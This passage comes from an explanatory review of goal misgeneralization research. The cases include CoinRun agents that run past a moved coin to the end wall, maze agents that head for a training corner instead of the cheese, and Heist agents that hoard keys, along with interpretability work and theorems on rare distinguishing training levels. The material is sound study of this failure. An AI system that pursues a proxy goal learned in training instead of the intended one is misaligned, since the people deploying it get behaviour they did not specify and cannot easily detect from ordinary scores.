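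The local view was not enough by itself. Another agent in the original comparison, a neural agent with a local view and a more complex memory network, often failed even on the small grids. The successful agent differed from the whole-grid agent in its view, its access to the last action and its type of network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

Parking is less clear, and the 2025 experiments don't identify a single factor behind the difference. The agent has to drive out of a space between two parked cars, and the space is tighter in the test than in training. The programs succeeded from 26% of starting positions in training and 16% in the test, and the neural policies from 86% and 18%. The programs' success rate fell much less, but the networks' average was slightly higher in the test. The programs did better on the stricter measure of solving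 all 100 test positions, which two of the 30 programs and none of the 15 networks did. According to the 2026 abstract, suitably trained networks can match or exceed programs on all three benchmarks. For Parking, the 2025 results support this only on average test success.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* explains the results by two conditions. The method must be able to express a policy that generalizes, and training must be able to find it. A network's low test score may mean only that training failed to find such a policy.

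### Lost perception or a changed target

None of these low scores shows that an agent was pursuing the wrong goal. Records of how the agent moved, how long it survived and how far it got help less in these tests than one might expect, though in principle they could distinguish an agent that misreads the picture from one with a different goal.

In one KAGE-Bench pair, agents train in colour and the test removes all colour. The success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but the average distance fell only from 499 pixels to 436, so the agents were still running to the right, only less efficiently. The lay summary of *KAGE-Bench* describes agents that keep moving forward yet never finish the level. But at the default speed of one pixel per step, an agent has to cover 490 pixels in 500 steps, so a delay of little more than ten steps turns a success into a failure.

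The return supports the same explanation. It fell by 593 points, but the 63 lost pixels account for only about 13 of those at the default rates. Nearly all the rest must have come from penalties for needless jumps and for time steps without progress. An agent that no longer recognised the steps in the ground would plausibly behave like this. A failure of perception is also the most likely explanation for another pair, in which the test adds seven moving shapes that look exactly like the agent. The success rate fell from 75% to 6%, perhaps because the network could no longer identify which shape it controlled.

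But KAGE-Bench couldn't have detected a changed target in agents that kept running right. The reward comes from moving forwards, and there is no coin or other object to collect, so an agent that pursues the reward and one that has merely learned to go right would do the same thing under every visual setting. Continued motion shows that some of the agent's skills have survived, but not what goal the agent is using them for. Results are even less informative when the agent moves much less. Agents trained on a black background travelled 456 pixels there and 124 against random visual noise, and distance alone can't show whether they were stuck or heading somewhere else.

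Survival is not informative in KAGE-Bench either, because the agent cannot die. In TORCS it can crash, and on one of the new tracks the fast drivers crashed after an average of 1,608 metres, so they had evidently kept the ability to steer. One would expect such a crash both from a driver that pursues the reward but has never needed to brake for a sharp turn and from a driver that goes as fast as possible on any track.

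Even complete success may not show what an agent is pursuing. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that an agent with a local view can escape Karel's mazes by following the right-hand wall. Such an agent could earn a perfect return on a maze far larger than any it had trained on without ever heading for the exit. Telling it apart from an agent that seeks the exit would require a maze where following the wall and heading for the exit take the agent in different directions, and where it can still see and move well enough to do either.

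## CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun's ordinary levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so they can't show whether an agent has learned to head for the coin or just to head right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to find out, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The same group presented a revised version at a machine-learning conference as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), where they changed the term "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization".

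The team trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 of Procgen's hard CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a GPU. With that many levels, the agent had little to gain from memorising them. The coin was in its usual place in every training level. The team then tested the agent, without further training, on levels that differed only in having the coin at a random reachable spot.

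The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

On an ordinary level, reaching the end means touching the coin, which finishes the episode. When the coin is elsewhere, nothing happens at the end wall, and the agent stays there until time runs out. Shah and colleagues later repeated the experiment, and their page *coinrun videos* shows episodes selected at random, not just the most striking failures. In these, the agent dodges monsters, goes to the end and finishes with zero reward. *CoinRun*, the 2023 paper by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, has a picture of an agent that jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Since the coin is still visible, this failure can't be explained by a lack of memory, which could make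 the network in the original experiment lose track of a coin that had scrolled off the screen.

The team also tested the moved coin on a network that Hilton and colleagues had published with their CoinRun study, which had found a coin detector. That network also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. It had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels used Procgen's version, so the images also differed somewhat from those in training. Even so, the result shows that a coin detector is little evidence of where an agent will go.

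In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues produce a different kind of failure in the same game, a capability failure, by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives. The agent fails even with the coin in its usual place, because it can no longer play from what it sees.

### Missed coins, deaths and lucky hits

An agent earns zero whether it dies, gets stuck behind an obstacle or waits at the end wall, so Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it reached the end but missed the coin. In the 2022 version, they measured the two rates on different levels, so the rates don't add up to a total failure rate.

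Collected coins need equal care, because an agent that merely runs right will hit many of them. The 2022 version estimates how many with an "invisible coin" baseline, in which the coin is present but the agent can't see it. Any coin the agent collects under those conditions is an accident. If $h_{\text{visible}}$ and $h_{\text{invisible}}$ are the shares of levels on which the agent gets the coin, the difference

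$$h_{\text{visible}} - h_{\text{invisible}}$$

measures how much seeing the coin helps. The agent has the same skills in both conditions, so neither a talent for jumping nor a habit of falling into pits can produce the difference. Hiding the coin shouldn't confuse the agent much either, since the coin is out of view for most of an ordinary level.

Shah and colleagues ran this check in their replication, which used 10 random seeds and 1,000 test episodes. The agent trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or hidden, so almost all of its successes on the moved-coin levels were accidental.

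Armstrong and colleagues used a weaker comparison, with an untrained policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. Their standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as in the original experiment. With the coin moved, the trained agent collected it on 59.13% of 50,000 levels and the untrained policy collected it on 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance with samples of this size, but the two policies differ in skill and possibly also in what they pursue. *CoinRun* attributes the difference to the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and supports this with observations of its behaviour. Testing the trained agent with an invisible coin would have shown more directly whether it pursues the coin.

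The small margin also reflects the design of the test. Much of what an agent learns in CoinRun helps it survive to the far end, and with the coin moved, getting there no longer earns a reward. On ordinary hard levels, the masked policy that sets the bottom of Procgen's scale earns about 5 of the 10 points, so learning to play can add up to 5 more. With the coin moved, the trained agent's advantage over a blind policy was about 0.36 points on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the two blind policies aren't the same.

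The 59.13% can't be compared with the failure rates in the original experiment. *CoinRun* says its score is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the original authors confirmed the two studies used different baselines.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

To see how stable the failure was, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin at a random spot 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, then tested them on levels where it was always at a random spot. At 2%, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as the agent trained without moved coins. Higher percentages reduced these failures further. Failures of capability became more frequent in the 2021 results, perhaps because reaching a coin at an arbitrary spot takes harder jumps than running right does.

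Two per cent is a small dose. Take the two hypothetical policies that both average 9.0 on ordinary levels, and suppose that with the coin moved, the one that goes to the coin still averages 9.0 while the one that goes right averages 5.5. If the coin has moved in a share $\alpha$ of the levels, their average returns differ by

$$(9.0 - 5.5)\,\alpha = 3.5\,\alpha.$$

When $\alpha = 0.02$, one policy averages 9.00 and the other 8.93, a difference of 0.07. Few people reading a table of held-out returns would consider that difference important.

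The training algorithm updates the policy from individual episodes, which carry more information than the average return. An agent that runs past a moved coin earns nothing instead of the usual 10. CoinRun episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes. If 2% of those have a moved coin, that makes at least 4,000, which is evidently enough to change what most agents do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since studied mazes in which such levels are even rarer.

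In another variation, Shah and colleagues let the coin's position vary in the training levels, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level. In the test, the coin could be anywhere. The agent learned to collect it wherever it was, and the videos show that it still dodged monsters and obstacles.

This result is stronger than it may seem, because the agent had never met a coin in the first four-fifths of a level. Running right and looking for the coin only near the end would have worked perfectly well in training. The agent seems instead to have learned something closer to "go to the coin if you can see it, and otherwise go right". That rule works wherever the coin is, since the agent starts at the left and has to search to the right.

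Both changes take little work and leave the reward function and the learning algorithm alone, but the designer has to know which regularity to break. Moving the coin in one level out of fifty is easy for someone who has noticed that it never moves, but the agent's ordinary scores don't reveal that regularity.

### The critic, the actor and the wall

The agent's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. The critic could in principle respond strongly to coins while the actor ignores them. This would reconcile the coin detector with the agent's behaviour.

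Koch and colleagues looked for such a mismatch. Attribution maps for the critic's estimate gave large weight to the end wall and only occasionally to the coin, enemies or buzzsaws. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. In one recorded episode with the coin moved, the critic's estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall than it ever did when the coin came into view.

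The 2022 version included a more systematic test with 950 images. The coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimate. The critic responded instead to the end wall, where the agent had always received its reward.

This makes sense given what the critic has to predict. The coin is worth 10 and is the only reward, so the expected return from a state $s$ is roughly

$$V(s) \approx 10\,p(s)\,\gamma^{k(s)},$$

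where $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent will get the coin, $k(s)$ is the number of steps it still needs, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999. With 200 steps to go, discounting alone reduces the coin's value to about 82%, and the hazards ahead reduce it further. When the end wall comes into view, few hazards remain and $k$ is small. In training the coin is always next to the wall, so a critic that has detected the wall gains almost nothing by detecting the coin as well.

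The actor might also have been aiming for the wall. To check, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases the agent ran straight through it and kept going right. An agent trying to reach the wall would have had some reason to stop there or turn back.

The actor had therefore learned the proxy "move right", while the critic had learned "reach the end wall". This is probably because they do different jobs. The critic predicts the return, which changes as the level goes on, so it needs a cue that changes too. The actor only needs to choose a good action, and moving right is a good choice throughout a level. It must avoid pits and enemies, but it doesn't need to recognise its destination. The two proxies never conflict on ordinary levels, so nothing in training makes them match.

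The wall test is limited because successful training episodes ended at the wall, so the actor never had to learn what to do after reaching it. Running on may reflect this gap in training more than a settled preference for going right. Either way, "reach the end of the level" overstates what the policy learned, though it predicts the agent's path well on any level with a solid wall.

The two proxies differ, so Hilton and colleagues could not have inferred what the actor was heading for even from a perfect account of what raises the critic's prediction.

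### Training on test levels without rewards

*CoinRun* also describes an agent that does turn back for the coin. It uses the company Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which is meant to work out several reward functions that all fit the training levels and then identify the intended one.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it could see which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, mainly by going right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps. The agent received no reward information in these unlabelled levels. ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

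The agent can choose between the two candidate reward functions by showing a person two images, each typical of what one candidate rewards. The person picks the image that shows the intended outcome, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen candidate in place of the game's reward. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates without asking a person.

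| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves (baseline) | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The final test used 50,000 levels that the ACE agent hadn't explored, but it was not zero-shot, because the agent had already explored and trained on other levels with the same change. *CoinRun* says that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the game's own reward, but a person who picks the coin image tells the agent what the reward is for. Only the prudent agent received no such help.

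The extra training also makes the improvement hard to interpret. The standard agent had no practice on levels with the coin moved, so the 12.57-point gap between it and the ACE agent could come partly from practice and partly from the new target. The comparison lacks a control agent that gets the same 100,000 steps with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward. If the prudent agent had equal practice, which the paper doesn't make explicit, the 6.28-point gap between the two ACE agents is a better estimate of the effect of the choice of target. ACE is also proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily check how it produced its two candidates.

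The agents' behaviour is more persuasive than the percentages. Where the standard agent jumps against the wall forever, the ACE agent goes back and takes the coin. In another level, the standard agent stays on the left near some monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin and finishes the level before the monsters can reach it.

The study also offers some support for calling the original failure goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent need only a little tuning, and an extra 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the original 200 million, were enough to change where the agent went. The support is partial because the tuned agent still failed to get the coin on 28.30% of levels, and the paper doesn't report how many of those failures were deaths.

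### Whether training ever specified the coin

The obvious objection to the experiment is that nobody told the agent to get the coin rather than go to the end. Cobbe and colleagues write that the goal of a CoinRun level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". An agent that runs to the end of such a level always collects the coin. A level with the coin halfway along doesn't fit that description, so it seems odd to fault the agent for what it does there.

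*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the opposite view. It uses the moved coin as an example of an AI learning the wrong goal from a correct specification, since the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the specification. The reward function covers every possible level, and when the coin is halfway along, it gives reward for reaching the coin, not the wall. In that sense the specified goal was correct. But the agent learns only from the rewards it received on the training levels, and those fit "go right" just as well. Shah and colleagues therefore describe such feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect.

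Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when the coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training. They reply that this is what makes the problem hard, and that more complex and realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that track the reward in training but not afterward.

They compare the agent's position to inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. Many reward functions fit any behaviour seen in a single environment, but watching the same person in environments that work differently can narrow them down. An agent in training likewise needs levels where the candidate reward functions give different results. The 2% experiment supports the comparison, because adding a few such levels produced most of the change in behaviour while the reward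 function and the algorithm stayed the same.

The reply is convincing for CoinRun, but the claim about realistic environments is less secure. Koch and colleagues argue for it on general grounds, and they say their experiments show such failures exist, not that they will occur in problems of practical interest.

Training left open whether the agent would learn to pursue the coin or move right, but its choice may not have been arbitrary. The team's explanation is that "move right" is a simpler rule for choosing actions than finding a coin and steering towards it, even though a yellow coin is easy to see. Maze experiments by Brown and Young suggest another reason. They trained some agents in two stages, with a different target object in each. When the second object shared a feature with the first, such as its shape, agents came to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have,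 apparently because the feature that already predicted reward blocked learning of the new one.

Something similar may happen in CoinRun. An agent that finds out early that going right leads to reward would have little left to learn from the coin. Brown and Young varied colours and shapes rather than positions, so this is a conjecture, but it can be tested. If it is right, levels with a moved coin should help less if they appear only late in training, when the habit of going right is already strong.

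## Mazes and keys: agents that follow a place, a colour or a useful object

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned to follow a direction. Langosco and colleagues altered two more Procgen games to see what else an agent might follow instead of the reward. They trained the new agents the same way, with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

### Cheese in the corner

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The generator normally puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues put it in the top right-hand corner of every training maze, then returned it to random spots for the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

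New mazes with the cheese still in the corner could not have revealed this. The generator builds mazes without loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. When the cheese is in the corner, an agent that looks for the cheese therefore makes the same moves as one that looks for the corner.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region, 1 to 16 squares wide, at the top right of the maze. They then tested these agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents did better as the training region grew, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A region 16 squares wide covers 41% of the largest mazes, which measure 25 by 25 squares.

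Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analysed 15 of these networks, with regions from 1 to 15 squares wide. They used mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide, and where the cheese lay outside the top right 5-by-5 squares. The networks with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese that far out. For each of the other 13, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from a few distances in the maze whether the agent will reach the cheese. The table gives the coefficient for the cheese's straight-line distance from the top right-hand square. A negative coefficient means the agent is less likely to reach cheese further from the corner.

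| Width of the training region | Share of a 25-by-25 maze | Coefficient for distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | −1.94 |
| 5 | 4.0% | −1.28 |
| 8 | 10.2% | −1.83 |
| 10 | 16.0% | −2.08 |
| 13 | 27.0% | −2.29 |
| 15 | 36.0% | −1.73 |

The coefficient was negative for all 13 networks and did not shrink steadily as the region grew. This is compatible with the rising scores, because the coefficient reflects how well location separates the mazes where the agent reaches the cheese from those where it doesn't, not how many there are of each kind. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so the individual values are rough.

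In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the failures by putting the coin at a random spot in 2% of training levels. Their agents therefore saw coins in many places, whereas the maze agents never saw cheese outside their training region. The layout of the two games may also matter. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level passes close to most coins and needs only a small detour to pick one up. In a maze, the route to the corner can split early from the route to the cheese and lead the agent away from it.

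### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second version of Maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. The target was always both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Ordinary unseen mazes contain only yellow lines, so an agent that follows colour would score the same there as one that follows shape.

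Neither choice was clearly wrong, because the agent had been rewarded for reaching yellow lines and there were none in the test. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted the agent to reach lines. The 89% is better read as a measure of which feature the agent followed when its reward had not favoured either one.

The preference for the yellow gem may also partly reflect what the agent could see. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the game's picture to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent receives made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, and the first agent they trained on it still preferred the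 yellow gem to the red line.

The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Because an agent heading for a yellow line still stepped on an invisible object first in about 20% of episodes, they counted reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line.

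Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this apparent switch from colour to shape by the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either grid. For an agent that relies on the red grid, a green line is hard to see and the yellow gem stands out. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both objects, and presumably chooses the line because its shape is familiar.

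To test the explanation, they trained another 100 agents on a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in the strength of its preference for the yellow gem over a red line. The choice of grid therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it also responded to shape.

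These differences barely showed in the unaltered task, where a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach its target, compared with 96 for random moves. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. They found one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved capably. A finding about what one trained network follows may therefore not hold for another network trained with the same code.

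Brown and Young, whose agents mostly followed shape, give another reason not to generalise from the yellow gem. They also found that an agent trained to reach one object and then a different one continued to favour features of the first, even those the second did not share. Two agents could therefore reach their current target equally well but choose differently in a new maze because of what each had learned earlier.

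### More keys than chests

The third game, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen's Heist, is a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches but gets no reward for doing so. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward.

With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k, c)$ chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the limit was $k$, and each key the agent left behind meant one fewer chest opened. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so the limit was $c$ and half of the keys were useless. For example, an agent can open at most three chests in a level with three keys and six chests, and also in one with six keys and three chests, where it has no use for the other three keys.

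The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and its average return was much lower than in training. Sometimes it noticed the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This was a mistake of perception, but it also suggests that the agent was pursuing keys rather than chests, because it went after the pictures of keys while a chest was still unopened.

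Unlike in the mazes, the training reward here distinguished the two goals, since a policy that collected keys but never opened a chest would have earned nothing. The agent learned to open chests but gave keys too much weight, which did no harm while keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became a proxy because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests. Unseen levels with the usual two chests per key would have no surplus keys, so they would not reveal that the agent collects more keys than it needs.

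Someone who looked only at the score might miss the agent's key hoarding even in the altered levels. Suppose the agent spends 100 extra steps collecting useless keys and then opens the last chest. With a discount factor of 0.999, the detour reduces the value of that chest by about 10%. If the experimenter adds up the rewards without discounting, as is common in reported scores, the detour does not change the total. Counting the keys the agent still holds at the end would show the hoarding directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used simpler grid-world versions of these games in their work on rare distinguishing levels.

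### Agents and devices

In each of these games, someone watched the agent and judged that it was competently pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to calculate this, which comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their goals. For example, a falling stone is easier to predict from the laws of motion than from a wish to reach the ground, while saying that a good Go program wants to win is a much shorter description than listing its weights.

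In this scheme, a device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal, which one describes with a reward function $R$. An observer records a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and asks how probable it is under each kind of description:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

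The first sum is over possible goals and the second is over possible devices $d$. Each sum is a mixture, or weighted average, of explanations. The weights $\eta$ are priors, which measure how plausible each goal or device is before the observer has seen anything. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

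The calculation also needs a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. Orseau and colleagues assume that it makes one of the best moves for that goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. They then average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If $T^+$ of the $T$ moves in a trajectory were best moves, this average contributes the factor

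$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{T^+}\varepsilon^{\,T-T^+}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

A goal gives a ten-move path a probability of 1/11 if all ten moves are the best ones for that goal, and 1/2,772 if only five are. Further factors account for moves that are equally good or equally bad. The goal of reaching a particular square therefore gives a high probability to a path that leads there efficiently.

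Langosco and colleagues tried this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all with equal prior weight. Their devices chose each move using only the previous move and the kind of cell ahead. They generated four kinds of path. In the table, a lower number in the two middle columns means a more probable path.

| Scripted path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
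|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row corresponds to the mouse that goes to the corner. The path earns little reward because it misses the real goal. But it is the shortest route to a particular square, so some goal in the mixture explains it well. No simple rule about the cell ahead can account for where the path turns. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

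In the third row, which represents lost skill, the path wanders at random for 50 steps unless it happens to cross the one route the policy has memorised. Neither mixture explains the wandering well, but the device mixture does slightly better. The probability of an agent is the same in the second and fourth rows, so we need the reward, not the comparison of mixtures, to distinguish a wrong target from the right one.

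Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths to be examples of each kind, so these results show that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. They did not calculate the mixtures for the agents they had trained on Procgen games. They acknowledge that defining a useful prior over goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In a grid, one can list every square as a possible goal, but in CoinRun the list might include the coin, the wall, the right-hand side, a high jump or any combination of these, and finding the best moves for even one of them is hard.

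The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of goals. Orseau and colleagues point out that a thermostat is about as easy to describe by a rule, "if it is too cold, start heating", as by a goal. "Run right and jump over whatever is in the way" could be a similar borderline case. A rich enough set of devices also includes one that can imitate any given agent, though the extra complexity lowers that device's prior weight by a fixed amount. Whether a system counts as an agent or a device therefore depends on the observer's assumptions, as the subtitle of *Agents and Devices*, "A Relative Definition of Agency", indicates.

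Policies that change goals partway also pose a difficulty. The 2018 method allows for occasional switches between goals, but Langosco and colleagues left that feature out. A mouse that heads for the corner until it comes near some cheese, then turns towards it, would therefore fit no single goal well.

### Inside a maze network

Mini and colleagues found roughly this behaviour in the network that had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region. In 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, for an average return of about 7.1 out of 10. An agent that always looks for the cheese but gets lost in two mazes out of seven would get the same score.

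The agent's failures were partly predictable, however. A regression on three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the top right-hand square, the straight line from the dividing point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the dividing point to the cheese. Leaving out the distance to the corner reduced the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point. An agent that maximised its discounted return would take account only of the number of steps.

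Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has turned the picture into 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared wherever the researchers put the cheese.

This match is only a correlation, like that of the coin detector in CoinRun. To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most probable move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though they appear to carry some other information too. The difference was much smaller in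 the average change in the probabilities of all moves throughout 30 mazes, which was 1.26% with the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random gave changes of 0.54% and 0.60% respectively, so their effect did not depend on the cheese in this way.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by hand. They set one number in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect for a square $t$ steps from the start, they used

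$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves $a_i$ that lead directly there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers are less impressive than they look. At 0.647 per move, an agent has only about a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step route without a single detour. Squares far from the route to the top right were harder to target, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

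Another edit made the agent usually behave as if the cheese were not there. Mini and colleagues recorded the activity of the whole layer with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They subtracted the difference, which they call the cheese vector, from the layer's activity at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the agent turned towards the cheese at the dividing point. Adding the vector instead did not make it seek cheese more.

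The researchers built a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a copy in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. They had therefore found a way to strengthen this tendency, but not everything that produces it. In some mazes the unedited agent also stopped at neither the cheese nor the corner, so these two goals don't fully describe its behaviour.

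Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. But the edits could also work by changing where the network locates the cheese, without changing what it pursues. Subtracting the cheese vector has a similar effect to hiding the cheese, which favours this reading. The agent's response to a false location is more informative about its goals. In their examples, the agent went to the false location when the replacement values came from a maze with cheese near the top right. If the cheese in that maze was far from the top right, the agent usually ignored the signal and headed for its old destination. This suggests that the agent had detected some of the real cheese it failed to reach, and that the network gives the cheese less weight the further it lies from the corner.

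## Mazes in which revealing levels are rare

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents run past it far less often. Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares, so it remained unclear how rare such levels can be before an agent stops learning from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question in 2025 with two theorems and three maze games in which they could set the share.

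### Formal definitions

The definitions compare two reward functions in the same level $\theta$: the true goal $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$. Let $V_R(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level when $R$ supplies the rewards. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible return:

$$\text{Regret}_R(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi',\theta) - V_R(\pi,\theta).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy has regret greater than $C$ under the true goal. The constant $C$ provides the reference point for "low reward" that Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks.

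A distinguishing level doesn't always expose an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose the proxy rewards a mouse for reaching the corner of a maze, the cheese blocks the only route there, and eating the cheese ends the episode. No policy can reach the corner, so every policy does equally well on the proxy, including one that never moves and so never eats the cheese. That makes the level distinguishing, even though a mouse that headed for the corner would eat the cheese on the way.

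The other definition describes a change between training and deployment. In training, a share $\alpha$ of levels is $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the distinguishing share rises to $\beta$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### A proxy that costs almost nothing in training

Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends with a policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a small threshold $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their first theorem shows that when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of the policies that training could end with pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its average return is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

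The proof is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. Consider a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. On the 99% of levels that are non-distinguishing, it does exactly as well as the best policy. On the other 1%, it can lose at most the full return of 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

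$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01,$$

which is within the threshold. Now suppose that every deployment level is distinguishing, with $C = 0.9$. The policy can then lose more than 0.9 on each of them.

This shows only that training could end with such a policy. A policy that goes for the cheese is also within the threshold, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model which of the two a network is more likely to learn. If $\alpha = 0$, even perfect optimization allows either policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a similar result for agents that remain capable in every situation.

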